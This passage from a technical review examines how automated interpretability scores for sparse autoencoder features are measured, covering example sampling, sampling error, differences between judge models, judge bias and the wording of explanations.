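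In early work, OpenAI's explainer did better with strongly activating examples than with random ones, according to Atkinson and Feucht. But EleutherAI found that for SAE features of GPT-2, explanations written from the top examples scored worse on detection and fuzzing than those written from a sample of all activating examples. The two results may be compatible, since OpenAI studied neurons, whose weaker activations often come from unrelated contexts, while EleutherAI's test covered all ten activation deciles. EleutherAI points out that scores should be higher when the examples shown to the explainer resemble the examples tested.

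### Why simulation uses top-and-random tests

Simulation tests mix strong and random passages because random text alone rarely contains any activations. If a feature fires in one of every 1,000 fragments, ten random fragments have a 99% chance of containing no activations. The correlation is then undefined, because the true activations don't vary. A study would need 5,000 random fragments to expect five activating ones, which is more than 5 million input tokens per feature at the one-call rate that Paulo and colleagues give. Adding the strongest fragments provides activations without such a large sample.

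According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI had another reason to use strong activations. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation that covers all its activations, but OpenAI still thought it worth checking whether the method would work if polysemanticity were solved. Strong activations roughly approximate that case because they are more likely to share one meaning.

Cunningham and colleagues take the 20 fragments with the highest activations, show five to the explainer and test on another five. They also test on random fragments, but only ones where the activation varies, so the feature is active somewhere in every test fragment. Scores are considerably lower on random fragments alone, though SAE features still score higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers. They think the random-only scores probably understate this lead, because SAE features are active on fewer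 tokens per fragment.

Tests with human raters have a similar bias. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues write in *Beyond Top Activations* that crowdsourced evaluations typically cover only the highest-activating inputs, which makes their results unreliable.

### What the explainer misses

Paulo and colleagues compared the three ways of choosing examples for the explainer on more than 500 features. They scored every explanation on their usual test of 200 items, whose activating examples cover all deciles. The table gives median scores.

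| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Uniform sample | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Explanations from top-activating examples were more specific. The judge rejected distractors more reliably when using these explanations, but it missed more weak activations. Accuracy fell towards the lower activation deciles for all three kinds of explanation, and it fell fastest for those from top-activating examples. A test using only strong activations would not have shown this decline.

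Explanations from broader samples score 0.03 to 0.04 higher on fuzzing, but this advantage depends on giving half the weight to activating examples. Precision on natural text depends far more on rejecting distractors, so a researcher searching a corpus for a feature's activations might prefer the narrower explanation despite its lower score.

Averaging also hides large differences in both directions. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B fires on "buffer" but also on "buff" and "Buffy". The explainer given top examples described the concept of a buffer as something that separates or protects, in settings from chemistry to data processing. When it was given examples from the whole distribution, its explanation also covered the colloquial words and the television show. This broader explanation scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrower one.

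The reverse happened for a layer 32 feature that concerns food, often leftovers. Given top examples, the explainer described the feature well, and the explanation scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. Given examples from the whole distribution, it produced an explanation about tokens next to prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored only 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. The test covered all deciles, so the food explanation must also fit many of the weaker activations to score so well. The explainer apparently missed the pattern when clear examples were mixed with less obvious ones.

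Paulo and colleagues picked these two features as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often either failure occurs. Since either kind of sample can fail, researchers could write one explanation from each and keep the one that scores higher. They would then need to rescore that explanation on new items, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance.

### How many examples, and how long

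Paulo and colleagues also varied the number of examples shown to the explainer. The scores are again medians.

| Examples shown | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Scores rise slightly up to 40 examples and then level off. One likely reason is that another 20 examples would rarely add a new context. If a tenth of a feature's activating passages come from a second context, a uniform sample of ten misses that context with probability 0.9^10, or 35%, but a sample of 40 misses it only 1.5% of the time. The explainer may also be a limit, since Paulo and colleagues observed the plateau only with Llama 3.1 70B. A stronger model might make better use of 60 examples.

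Example length mattered even less. Median fuzzing scores stayed between 0.74 and 0.76 across the three window lengths Paulo and colleagues tried, although embedding scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.70. Chen found that shorter windows raised the simulation judge's score, but the two results are compatible because Chen kept the explanations fixed and changed only the test.

An average over many features can also hide the few that depend on distant text. Paulo and colleagues expect their 32-token windows to capture such features poorly. If a feature fires on a closing bracket only when the matching bracket opened 50 tokens earlier, no 32-token example can include both brackets. Longer windows would require either fewer examples or a more capable and expensive explainer.

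### The sampling error of one score

Even with a fixed explanation and judge, a score depends on which items the program happened to pick. Let $p_+$ be the judge's long-run success rate on activating examples and $p_-$ its success rate on distractors. If the test has $n_+$ activating examples and $n_-$ distractors, and the judge's errors are independent, the standard error of balanced accuracy is

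$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{p_+(1-p_+)}{n_+} + \frac{p_-(1-p_-)}{n_-}}$$

With both rates at 0.8 and ten items of each kind, each fraction is 0.16/10 = 0.016, so the standard error is half the square root of 0.032, or about 0.09. A 95% interval extends roughly 0.18 on either side, so a true balanced accuracy of 0.80 could easily be measured as 0.65 or 0.95. With 100 items of each kind, the standard error is about 0.03 and the interval extends about 0.06 on either side.

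When two explanations are scored on separate sets of items, the gap between them must be larger still to be meaningful, because both scores contain error. The standard error of the difference is 0.13 with 10 + 10 items and 0.04 with 100 + 100. The gaps for the "buffer" and food features are 0.15 or more, well beyond what chance would produce in tests of 200 items. If both explanations are scored on the same items, some of the error cancels and smaller gaps become meaningful.

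Most of the error usually comes from the smaller group of items. Neuronpedia's fuzzing runs use 20 activating examples and five distractors, which gives a standard error of 0.10 at the same success rates. The five distractors account for 80% of the variance, so doubling the number of activating examples would barely reduce the standard error.

However, an equal split between activating examples and distractors isn't always best. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of activating examples and rejects 98% of random distractors, as may happen with a narrow explanation. The result for each distractor is then nearly certain in advance, so using more activating examples and fewer distractors gives a more precise score. With 70 items, the standard error is 0.038 for 50 activating examples and 20 distractors, compared with 0.043 for 35 of each.

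### Sample sizes in use

The table compares four designs. To make them comparable, the last column gives the standard error that balanced accuracy would have if both success rates were 0.8, although not all of these studies use balanced accuracy.

| Design | Shown to the explainer | Activating examples in test | Random distractors in test | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAEBench* | 10 top, 5 weighted by activation | 4 | 10 | 0.12 |
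| EleutherAI, detection | 10 to 40, depending on the experiment | 50 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Delisle and Tan | up to 10 top, 5 from each quarter of the range | up to 50 | 50 | 0.04 |
| Paulo and colleagues | 40 | 100 | 100 | 0.03 |

EleutherAI must have drawn five activating examples from each decile, because a figure caption in its post gives 50 activating and 20 non-activating examples. The post's wording, "five activating examples from deciles", could also mean five in total. Using only five would have nearly doubled the standard error, to 0.10.

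SAEBench has by far the smallest test, with 14 windows of 21 tokens for each feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* describes how these are chosen. For each feature, SAEBench collects 12 non-overlapping windows around the strongest activations, seven around weaker activations sampled with probability proportional to their strength, and ten around random positions. It gives the explainer ten of the top windows and five of the weighted ones. The remaining two top windows, two weighted windows and ten random windows form the test.

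A window counts as activating if the feature's activation on any token exceeds 1% of its highest activation in the top windows. Weaker activations count as silence, even if they are above zero. A random window can also pass this threshold, in which case the judge should accept it.

With four activating windows, the fraction that the judge identifies correctly can usually be only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. SAEBench reports plain accuracy, which drops by 0.07 with each wrong answer. These scores are too coarse to rank individual features or to show which of two explanations of the same feature is better.

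### Items that share a prompt

The formula for the standard error assumes that answers are independent, but judges usually answer several items at once. Paulo and colleagues put five in a prompt, and SAEBench puts in all 14. If the judge misunderstands the explanation in one prompt, it may get several items wrong together. Its answer to a borderline passage may also depend on the other passages in the prompt. For example, a sentence about a defensive end might seem to match "American football positions" beside four recipes, but not beside four sentences about tight ends. If the program can't parse the reply, it loses every item in the prompt.

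If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's errors on two items in the same prompt and each prompt has $m$ items, the variance of the average grows by a factor of about

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With an assumed $\rho$ of 0.2, putting five items in each prompt multiplies the variance by 1.8, which raises the standard error for 100 + 100 items from 0.028 to 0.038. Putting 14 items in one prompt multiplies the variance by 3.6, so the test carries about as much information as four independent items.

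The real effect on balanced accuracy may be smaller. If some prompts simply make the judge accept more examples of both kinds, it gets more activating examples right but more distractors wrong, and these changes partly cancel.

When examples share a prompt, a study can estimate the error in its score by repeatedly drawing whole prompts at random, with replacement, recomputing the score each time and measuring how much it varies. This doesn't work for SAEBench's test of a single feature, which has only one prompt.

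The alternative is one passage per prompt, which costs more because each prompt repeats the instructions and solved examples. Paulo and colleagues need 17,000 input tokens for detection on 100 passages, with five passages per prompt. About 11,900 of those tokens are repeated text, or about 600 for each of the 20 prompts. One passage per prompt would raise the total to roughly 65,000 tokens, although a provider can cache the repeated text, which would reduce the extra cost.

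### Enough features to compare dictionaries

A comparison of two dictionaries has another source of error, because it usually covers only a sample of their features, and some features are much easier to explain than others. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, the middle half of fuzzing scores for the larger Gemma 2 9B dictionary ran from 0.67 to 0.86. If the scores are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 0.14, which is five times the sampling error of a single score based on 200 items.

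If a study scores $F$ features from each dictionary, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about $0.14\sqrt{2/F}$. With 100 features each, this is 0.02, so a gap of 0.03, like the one between the two Gemma 2 9B dictionaries, could easily be chance. With 500 features each, it is 0.009, and the same gap would be more than three standard errors. Adding test items per feature can't replace scoring more features, because it doesn't reduce the variation between features.

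For a fixed number of judged items, it is usually better to score many features roughly than a few precisely. Suppose the budget is 20,000 items for one dictionary. With 200 items for each of 100 features, the standard error of the average is about 0.014. With 20 items for each of 1,000 features, it is about 0.005, even though each single score is three times as noisy. (The explainer would have to write ten times as many explanations, so the total cost would be higher.)

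SAEBench can use such small tests because it scores 1,000 features per dictionary by default, which averages out most of the noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the average varied by only about 0.004 between repeats. Cunningham and colleagues used 150 features per comparison, which was enough to detect the large differences they found in early layers but not gaps of a few hundredths.

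Two of SAEBench's four activating windows contain the strongest activations, and the weighted draw makes the other two likely to contain fairly strong ones as well. All features share this bias, so averaging over more of them doesn't remove it, and the average score is a poor measure of how well the explanations cover weak activations.

### Leaving out rarely active features

Studies leave a feature out of the average if it fires too rarely to provide enough examples. Cunningham and colleagues skip any feature whose activation varies in fewer than 20 of 50,000 fragments. They would skip the "don't stop" neuron from the earlier example, which fires in one context in 10,000 and so would fire in about five fragments. SAEBench searches 2 million tokens and needs 19 activating windows per feature for its full design, so a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 would only just qualify. Paulo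 and colleagues need 140 activating examples per feature, 40 for the explainer and 100 for the test.

Excluding rarely active features can bias a comparison if one dictionary loses more features than the other. In Paulo and colleagues' sample, 30% of the features in the 131,000-feature dictionary fired 200 times or fewer, compared with about 10% in the 16,000-feature dictionary. Suppose a study excluded all of these, and the remaining features had an average score of 0.76 in the larger dictionary and 0.73 in the smaller one. If the excluded features would have averaged 0.55 in both dictionaries, the smaller dictionary would lead by 0.71 to 0.70 when all features were included. The larger dictionary would stay ahead only if the excluded features averaged more than about 0.63.

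The direction of the bias is hard to guess, because a rare feature might respond to a single surname, which is easy to describe, or to an odd mixture of contexts that has no good description. Features that never fired in the sample have no score, and it is debatable whether to count them as failures or as absent.

The comparison between SAE features and other directions has the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues' rule could exclude many sparse features but would rarely exclude neurons or principal components, which are active on most text. Their result therefore applies to the SAE features that activate more often, and not necessarily to the whole dictionary.

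Which features count as rare also depends on the text. When Paulo and colleagues replaced their web text with the Pile, a collection closer to the dictionary's training data, the share of features in the larger dictionary that fired fewer than 200 times fell from 30% to 15%, and the share that never fired fell from 15% to 1%. Increasing the context from 256 to 1,024 tokens on the original web text also reduced the share that never fired, to 5%. A study can reduce the bias by comparing features with similar firing rates across the two dictionaries. It should also report what share of each dictionary it left out, so that readers can work out how badly the missing features would have to score to change the result.

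## The choice of judge model

A larger test reduces the random error in a score, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a training method that discourages similar features from sharing a concept, includes an example of its judge prompt. The explanation is "this neuron fires on words describing round or circular shapes", followed by four such words. One of the 15 test passages mentions the eleventh round of a racing season. A judge that matches the listed words would accept this passage, and one that checks for shapes would reject it. A third might predict that a feature of this kind fires on any "round". The same explanation may therefore get different scores from different judges.

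### Judges too weak to apply an explanation

Suppose a judge applies the explanation correctly to a share $c$ of the items and guesses on the rest. If a perfect judge would have measured a balanced accuracy of $S^*$, this one measures, on average,

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2} + c\,(S^* - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

With $c$ = 0.6, an explanation that should score 1.0 scores 0.80, and one that should score 0.80 scores 0.68. The weak judge lowers both scores and shrinks the gap between them from 0.20 to 0.12, so a study needs more features to detect the gap.

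Paulo and colleagues gave the same explanations to three judges. The table shows the median scores.

| Judge | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The smallest judge has the lowest median on all three tasks, and the two larger judges differ mainly in simulation. The smallest judge's fuzzing and detection figures are identical, including the quartiles, to the paper's figures for Llama 3.1 8B as the explainer, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

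A higher average score doesn't necessarily mean a better judge. Claude's median detection score is slightly lower than Llama 3.1 70B's, but its scores are more spread out. The middle half runs from 0.58 to 0.87, compared with 0.63 to 0.85 for Llama. This could mean that Claude separates good explanations from bad ones more sharply.

How capable a judge needs to be depends on the task. On fuzzing, Llama 3.1 8B scored about three quarters as far above chance as the larger Llama. On Paulo and Belrose's intruder task, where the judge has to find the one passage in five that doesn't activate the feature, Llama 3.1 8B was right 27% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

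Training can partly make up for size. Paulo and Belrose's embedding scores, which compare passages with other passages, come from a model with 400 million parameters. Without extra training, these scores correlated at 0.42 with people's accuracy on the intruder task. Training the embedding model on about 300 well-explained features from a different model raised the correlation to 0.78, about the same as for Llama 3.1 70B on the intruder task itself.

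Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Llama 3.1 models date from 2024, so these results don't show how well current models simulate. A stronger judge may no longer raise detection scores much. When Jin and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with the larger GPT-5, both from 2025, the average score fell by between 0.002 and 0.009 for all five kinds of dictionary they tested.

Even small models have partly caught up with the original judge in simulation. On the 400 OpenAI neurons, Chen found no clear difference in correlation between Llama 3.1 8B and the GPT-4 simulations from 2023, although Llama did worse on rank correlation. Jev, the commercial judge from September 2026, scored higher than both.

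Recent studies don't always use recent judges. Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro in September 2026, but a month later *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

### The same judge on different machines

The same judge model can give different scores on different machines. In Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs on the same 500 GPT-2 features, Llama 3.1 70B had an average balanced accuracy of 0.812 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had 0.864. When Chen ran Llama 3.1 70B locally on these items with the same prompt, it scored 0.861. Moving Llama to another machine therefore changed its score by 0.049, almost as much as replacing it with Gemini.

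Chen's program sampled the replies with some randomness, but that should largely average out over 500 features. Differences in software or in the numerical precision of the weights are more likely causes. In most of their experiments, Paulo and colleagues compressed Llama's weights to 4 bits each, which could affect scores.

Newer versions don't always score higher either. On another 50 features, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.858 and its successor 0.841. Hosted judges also become unavailable. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash in June 2026, so nobody can rerun the half of the stored scores that came from it.

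Some judges lose points because of formatting. The fuzzing prompt asks for a list of ones and zeros. Chen's program couldn't read 16 of Llama's 8,102 replies, but it couldn't read a quarter of those from Gemma 3 27B, a newer model. Most of Gemma's unreadable replies contained malformed lists, with stray text or doubled commas. Chen left out the unreadable replies, which reduced the main comparison to 386 of 500 features. If a study counted them as wrong answers instead, a judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.86 would drop to about 0.65.

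### Judges that guess beyond the explanation

A strong judge can make a poor explanation look good by inferring a better one from the passages in the prompt. Suppose the explanation is "the word 'stop'" and a detection prompt contains four passages with "don't stop" and one about a bus stop. The judge might reject the bus stop passage because the other four are alike. The broad explanation would then score as well as the correct one, "the phrase 'don't stop'".

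Strong models can notice such patterns without an explanation, since the intruder task requires them to. This doesn't show how often they do so during detection. Randomly assigned explanations score only about 0.51, but this control can't rule out guessing, because a judge given an irrelevant explanation may see that four passages belong together and still have no reason to accept them.

A better control would put one passage in each prompt instead of the usual five and compare the scores. If scores fell more for vague explanations than for precise ones, the judge had probably been using the other passages to infer what the vague explanations left out.

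### Leaning towards yes or no

Some judges accept doubtful passages more readily than others, and the prompt can make a judge more or less lenient. Jin and colleagues tell their judge not to be "overly specific" in interpreting the explanation, which favours a yes. Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing prompt favours a no, because every marked token has to fit the explanation. They also tell the judge that all, some or none of the examples may be correct, so that it doesn't assume a fixed share of them are.

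In Chen's local runs, Llama 3.1 70B tended to answer no. It rejected 97.3% of the distractors, and its balanced accuracy of 0.861 implies that it accepted only about 75% of the activating examples. Gemma 3 27B was more lenient and rejected 87% of the distractors.

Whether leniency raises or lowers balanced accuracy depends on the distractors. The table shows two invented judges with the same explanation.

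| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts activating examples | 75% | 90% |
| Accepts random distractors | 3% | 8% |
| Accepts hard distractors | 20% | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy, random distractors | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Balanced accuracy, hard distractors | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The lenient judge scores higher on random distractors because few of them come close to fitting the explanation. It scores lower on hard distractors. So if a study changes the judge and the distractors at the same time, readers can't tell which caused a change in the score.

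AUROC avoids much of this problem if the program reads the judge's confidence for each item. A judge that is more confident about every item by the same amount still ranks the items in the same order, so its AUROC doesn't change.

Ratings are more vulnerable to a lenient judge because there is no true answer to check them against. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 100 features per method from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations were. Their own method averaged 4.44 and the next best 4.25. A lenient judge would raise both averages, but this would not affect the comparison if it were equally lenient with both methods. Zeng and colleagues sensibly also compared GPT-4o's ratings with people's.

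### The order of the items

A judge may also treat a passage differently depending on its position in the prompt. Paulo and colleagues put five shuffled passages in each prompt. If the judge tends to accept the first passage, shuffling spreads the extra acceptances over activating examples and distractors alike. The bias then pulls the average score towards chance, as guessing would.

Shuffling protects a comparison less well if the program reuses the same shuffle. Chen found that Neuronpedia's program uses a fixed random seed, so two features with the same mix of items and the same number of marks on the distractors have their distractors in the same places. If the judge's answer tends to be no in those places, both features score too high, and averaging over many such features doesn't help.

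The evidence Chen cites on order comes from general research on language models as judges. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) is also a general study. It examined several types of bias in seven judges, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, using 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and altering the material in ways meant to raise or lower the judge's score. The bias was strongly asymmetric and varied with its type and the subject area. These judges graded answers to benchmark questions, so the size of the effects may not carry over to feature explanations.

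A study could test for position bias directly with little effort by scoring the same items in several orders and comparing how often the judge accepts an item in each position.

### One model as explainer and judge

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write explanations and to score them, and SAEBench also uses one model for both. Oikarinen and Weng argue that the two should be different models. They worked on image classifiers, where the judge reads an explanation and predicts how strongly a neuron responds to each picture. An explainer might describe a neuron in a code no person could read, or with a concept it applies wrongly. The score could still be high if the judge can decode the description or makes the same mistake.

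Suppose a neuron fires on huskies, but the explainer mistakes them for wolves and writes "wolves". A judge that makes the same mistake would predict high activations for pictures of huskies, and the explanation would score well. A person who relied on the explanation would try pictures of wolves and find that the neuron doesn't fire. The same could happen with text if both models took "formal tone" to mean only legal boilerplate, while most people would include academic prose.

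Using two models helps only if they make different mistakes. Oikarinen and Weng's explainer and judge are both versions of SigLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. They differ in size, but Oikarinen and Weng calibrated both on the same labelled pictures. Calibration should bring their predictions closer to people's, but such closely related models may still make some of the same mistakes.

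A study can measure how much a judge favours its own explanations by having two models score both sets. Let $s_{AB}$ be the average score that judge $A$ gives to explanations written by $B$. The average self-preference is

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_{AA} - s_{AB}) + (s_{BB} - s_{BA})\right]$$

If one model simply writes better explanations, this raises one bracket and lowers the other, so the difference roughly cancels out.

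Paulo and colleagues compared explanations written by Claude and Llama, apparently with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge throughout. The two models' median scores were within 0.01 of each other on fuzzing, detection and simulation. Explanations written by people, for 100 features, had a simulation score of 0.36, higher than either model's. These results show no sign that Llama strongly favoured its own explanations, but if Claude's were in fact better, Llama's preference for its own could have hidden the difference. Claude's scores for its own explanations are still needed to complete the test.

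Delisle and Tan's swap of Qwen and Mistral can't measure self-preference, because neither model ever judged its own explanations.

Chen's comparison on the OpenAI neurons provides some indirect evidence that GPT-4 did not gain much from reading its own wording. GPT-4 wrote the explanations, but Jev predicted the activations from them better than GPT-4 did. However, Jev may simply be the better simulator, which could outweigh a modest advantage for GPT-4.

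Liu and colleagues also use one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for both jobs, and warn that its outputs may reflect its biases. As a check, two of them rated the explanations without seeing the automatic scores or each other's ratings.

### The intruder test

One attraction of the intruder test, which Paulo and Belrose first described in 2025, is that it uses no explanation, so a feature's score can't depend on a shared misreading of one. They tested dictionaries of 32,000 features for four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters.

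For each question, the program chooses one of the ten activation deciles and draws four passages from it that activate the feature. It adds a fifth passage, the intruder, which activates other features but not this one. All five are 32 tokens long. The program marks the active tokens in the four activating passages and random tokens in the intruder. The intruder gets as many marks as the activating passages have on average, rounded down. The judge answers with the intruder's number, and the feature's score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the deciles.

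In the version published in 2026, Paulo and Belrose extended the human test, which they took themselves, from 56 to 105 features. The results changed only slightly from those given earlier. They answered 64% correctly, and their scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. On the strongest activations, they were right 78% of the time.

People usually scored higher than the models. Paulo and Belrose find this reassuring, because it suggests that the models aren't using complicated patterns that people can't see.

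The marks could in principle give the intruder away, as in fuzzing, because random marks are often scattered while a feature may fire on neighbouring tokens. A judge that relied on this cue should do well even on features without a clear meaning. But people scored below 30% on about one feature in seven, so the cue can't have helped them much on those.

Leaving out the explanation, as the intruder test does, doesn't make the ranking of features much more accurate. People's intruder scores had a correlation of 0.75 with a language model's intruder scores and 0.77 with fuzzing scores, which do depend on an explanation. The correlation with detection scores was only 0.48.

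How the judge picks the intruder can also affect the score. In a variant of the test, all five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different decile. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak passage among four of the strongest in 51% of cases. With a strong passage among weak ones, it was right only about 13% of the time, well below chance. The judge probably picks the passage that fits the common theme least well. The strong passage may fit it best, so the judge picks one of the weak ones.

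### Agreement between judges

Agreement between two judges shows that their scores don't depend much on which of them a study uses. It doesn't show that the scores are right. Suppose judge $j$ gives feature $i$ the score

$$s_{ij} = q_i + b_i + e_{ij}$$

where $q_i$ is the true quality of the explanation, $b_i$ an error that both judges share and $e_{ij}$ an error of judge $j$ alone. If these parts are independent and have variances $\sigma_q^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the correlation between the two judges is

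$$\frac{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

If the true quality has a variance of 0.5, the judges' shared error 0.4 and each judge's independent error 0.1, the judges' scores have a correlation of 0.90 with each other but only 0.71 with the true quality. More variance in the shared error would make the judges agree more. If both judges scored every feature 0.1 too high, the correlation wouldn't change.

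Jin and colleagues compared C2R, their own method, with established dictionary designs. They checked their judge, GPT-5-mini, by scoring all the dictionaries again with GPT-5, using 128 features per dictionary.

| Dictionary | Average score, GPT-5-mini | Average score, GPT-5 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2R | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.94 |
| Batch TopK | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.89 |
| OrtSAE | 0.920 | 0.915 | 0.81 |
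| Matryoshka | 0.912 | 0.903 | 0.89 |
| TopK | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.94 |

Both judges rank the dictionaries in the same order, which is good evidence that TopK scores lower on this test with either judge. However, the top three scores are within 0.007 of one another, and the paper reports an uncertainty of about 0.01 for Batch TopK over five training runs. Their order could change with another training run even if the judges agreed perfectly. Both judges also belong to the same OpenAI model family, so they may well share mistakes.

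Jin and colleagues therefore also compared GPT-5-mini with three people, who wrote their own explanations for 30 features and made 450 predictions each. On average, 97.3% of the predictions matched the model's, but the correlation between the scores was only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three people. The correlation can be this low despite the high agreement because most scores are close to the maximum, so a few answers determine which features rank higher. With 15 passages per feature, a single answer changes the score by 0.07.

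Two models' scores correlate at about 0.9 with each other and 0.74 with people's scores. An error shared by the models would produce this gap, but so would noise in the people's scores or differences between the people's explanations and the model's.

The intruder test has the advantage of using judges from different companies and no explanations. The table gives the Pearson correlations that Paulo and Belrose found.

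| Judge | With people | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.83 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The three other strong models agree more closely with Claude than with people. Most of the gap in the table could be noise, because people answered only 10 to 20 questions per feature, while each model answered 100. If the features' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the noise from so few questions would limit even a perfect judge's correlation with people to about 0.9. The models could also agree more with each other because they learn from similar text and share habits that people lack.

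People don't agree perfectly with one another either. On 40 features with only three to five questions each, the two researchers' scores had a correlation of 0.87, while Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one researcher's and 0.69 with the other's. A study that validates its judge against a single person could reach quite different conclusions depending on the person chosen.

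## The length, wording and structure of explanations

A judge knows a feature only from its explanation, so two accurate explanations can score differently because one is easier to apply. For the "don't stop" neuron, the phrase "pleas not to stop" makes the judge decide which wordings count, while the list "'don't stop' or 'can't stop'" leaves little to decide. A full sentence could add that the neuron fires on the final word, usually in encouragement. Naming the token helps in simulation and fuzzing, but a judge may treat "usually in encouragement" as a requirement and reject passages where the neuron fires in other contexts.

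### How much length adds

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* directly tested the effect of explanation length on 2,240 features from 28 dictionaries. The explainer explained each feature under three different word limits. The judge then had to rank three passages with low, medium and high activation, which guessing would get right one time in six.

| Word limit in the prompt | Average words written | Correct rankings |
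|---|---|---|
| 15 | 23.0 | 57.3% |
| 30 | 29.3 | 58.9% |
| 60 | 35.5 | 60.2% |

Twelve extra words raised accuracy by about three points. Some of that gain may have come from sentences no longer being cut short, because the program also raised the cap on generated tokens from 40 to 160.

Among the features that contribute most to the dictionary's total activation, those with low ranking scores had slightly longer explanations (23.9 words) than those with high scores (22.3). This is probably because features that are hard to describe need more words, not because longer explanations lower the scores.

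Some true details can't raise a score because the task doesn't test them. In another experiment, the paper paired correct explanations of 80 synthetic features with versions that reversed which of two triggers was stronger. The ranking task scored the correct version higher for all 80 features, and a task that predicts activation levels did so for 67. Yes-or-no tasks did so for at most 22, because both versions imply the same yes-or-no answers. A clause such as "strongest on X, weaker on Y" therefore doesn't raise a detection score.

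### Formal patterns

The token patterns that Gao and colleagues used need no judge but can't express meanings. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, keep the formal structure but rely on a judge to interpret meaning. Their language has three basic parts. A symbol matches an exact string, a lexeme matches any form of a word, and a field matches any member of a category. For example, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` matches "expected to" and "expects to", and `[:field days of the week:]` matches "Monday". Other parts restrict a pattern to a context, allow alternatives or make an element optional.

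Boggust and colleagues compared these patterns with English descriptions from two common prompts, using GPT-4o mini as explainer and judge. To measure consistency, they described the same features five times from different random samples of activating text.

| Form of explanation | Median length in characters | Identical descriptions of the same feature |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic regex | 41 | 33.6% |
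| English, prompt based on OpenAI's | 55 | 12.2% |
| English, prompt based on EleutherAI's | 139 | 0.0% |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that the patterns score on par with English, but their statistical tests only partly support this. They tested whether the patterns were at most 5% worse, and report success for clarity on all three dictionaries, but for detection and responsiveness on only one each. The explainer was also given different numbers of examples (ten for the patterns, five and 20 for English), so form isn't the only difference. Still, patterns less than a third as long as the longer English descriptions scored little worse, if at all. That is surprising, because the judge had learned the pattern language from a short description in its prompt. They did see it misread some of the parts.

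Twenty-four AI experts also wrote three phrases that should activate a feature and one near miss that shouldn't. They separated the two at least as well with the patterns as with English descriptions on nine of 12 features. One English description said that "expected to" often indicates anticipation. A participant thought the feature would activate only when the phrase indicated anticipation, and offered a sentence about the phrase's meaning as the near miss, but it activated the feature strongly.

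Short explanations can also mislead. Many people who were given only "days of the week" as a field wrote the single word "Monday", which barely activated a feature that responds to weekdays inside full sentences. The English version, which mentioned "specific events", led people to write longer, more successful phrases.

### One label for many features

A short label may also fit many features equally well. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) calls this descriptive collision and counts how often it occurs in labels that experts wrote for features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M in an earlier project on circuits. The 722 features have only 235 different labels, averaging three words. "Plural nouns" is the label for 101 features, and 82% of the features share their label with at least one other.

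The loss can be measured in bits. Identifying one of $N$ equally likely features takes $\log_2 N$ bits. If $n_a$ features have the label $a$, a reader who knows the label still has $n_a$ candidates, so the label supplies on average

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Suppose four of eight features are labelled "plural nouns" and the other four each have a unique label. Identifying one of the eight takes 3 bits. Half the time the label leaves four candidates, which take another 2 bits to tell apart. The average shortfall is therefore 1 bit, and the labels supply the other 2. For the 722 features, identification takes 9.50 bits and the labels supply 6.65, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features. The label "plural nouns" alone accounts for 0.93 of the missing bits.

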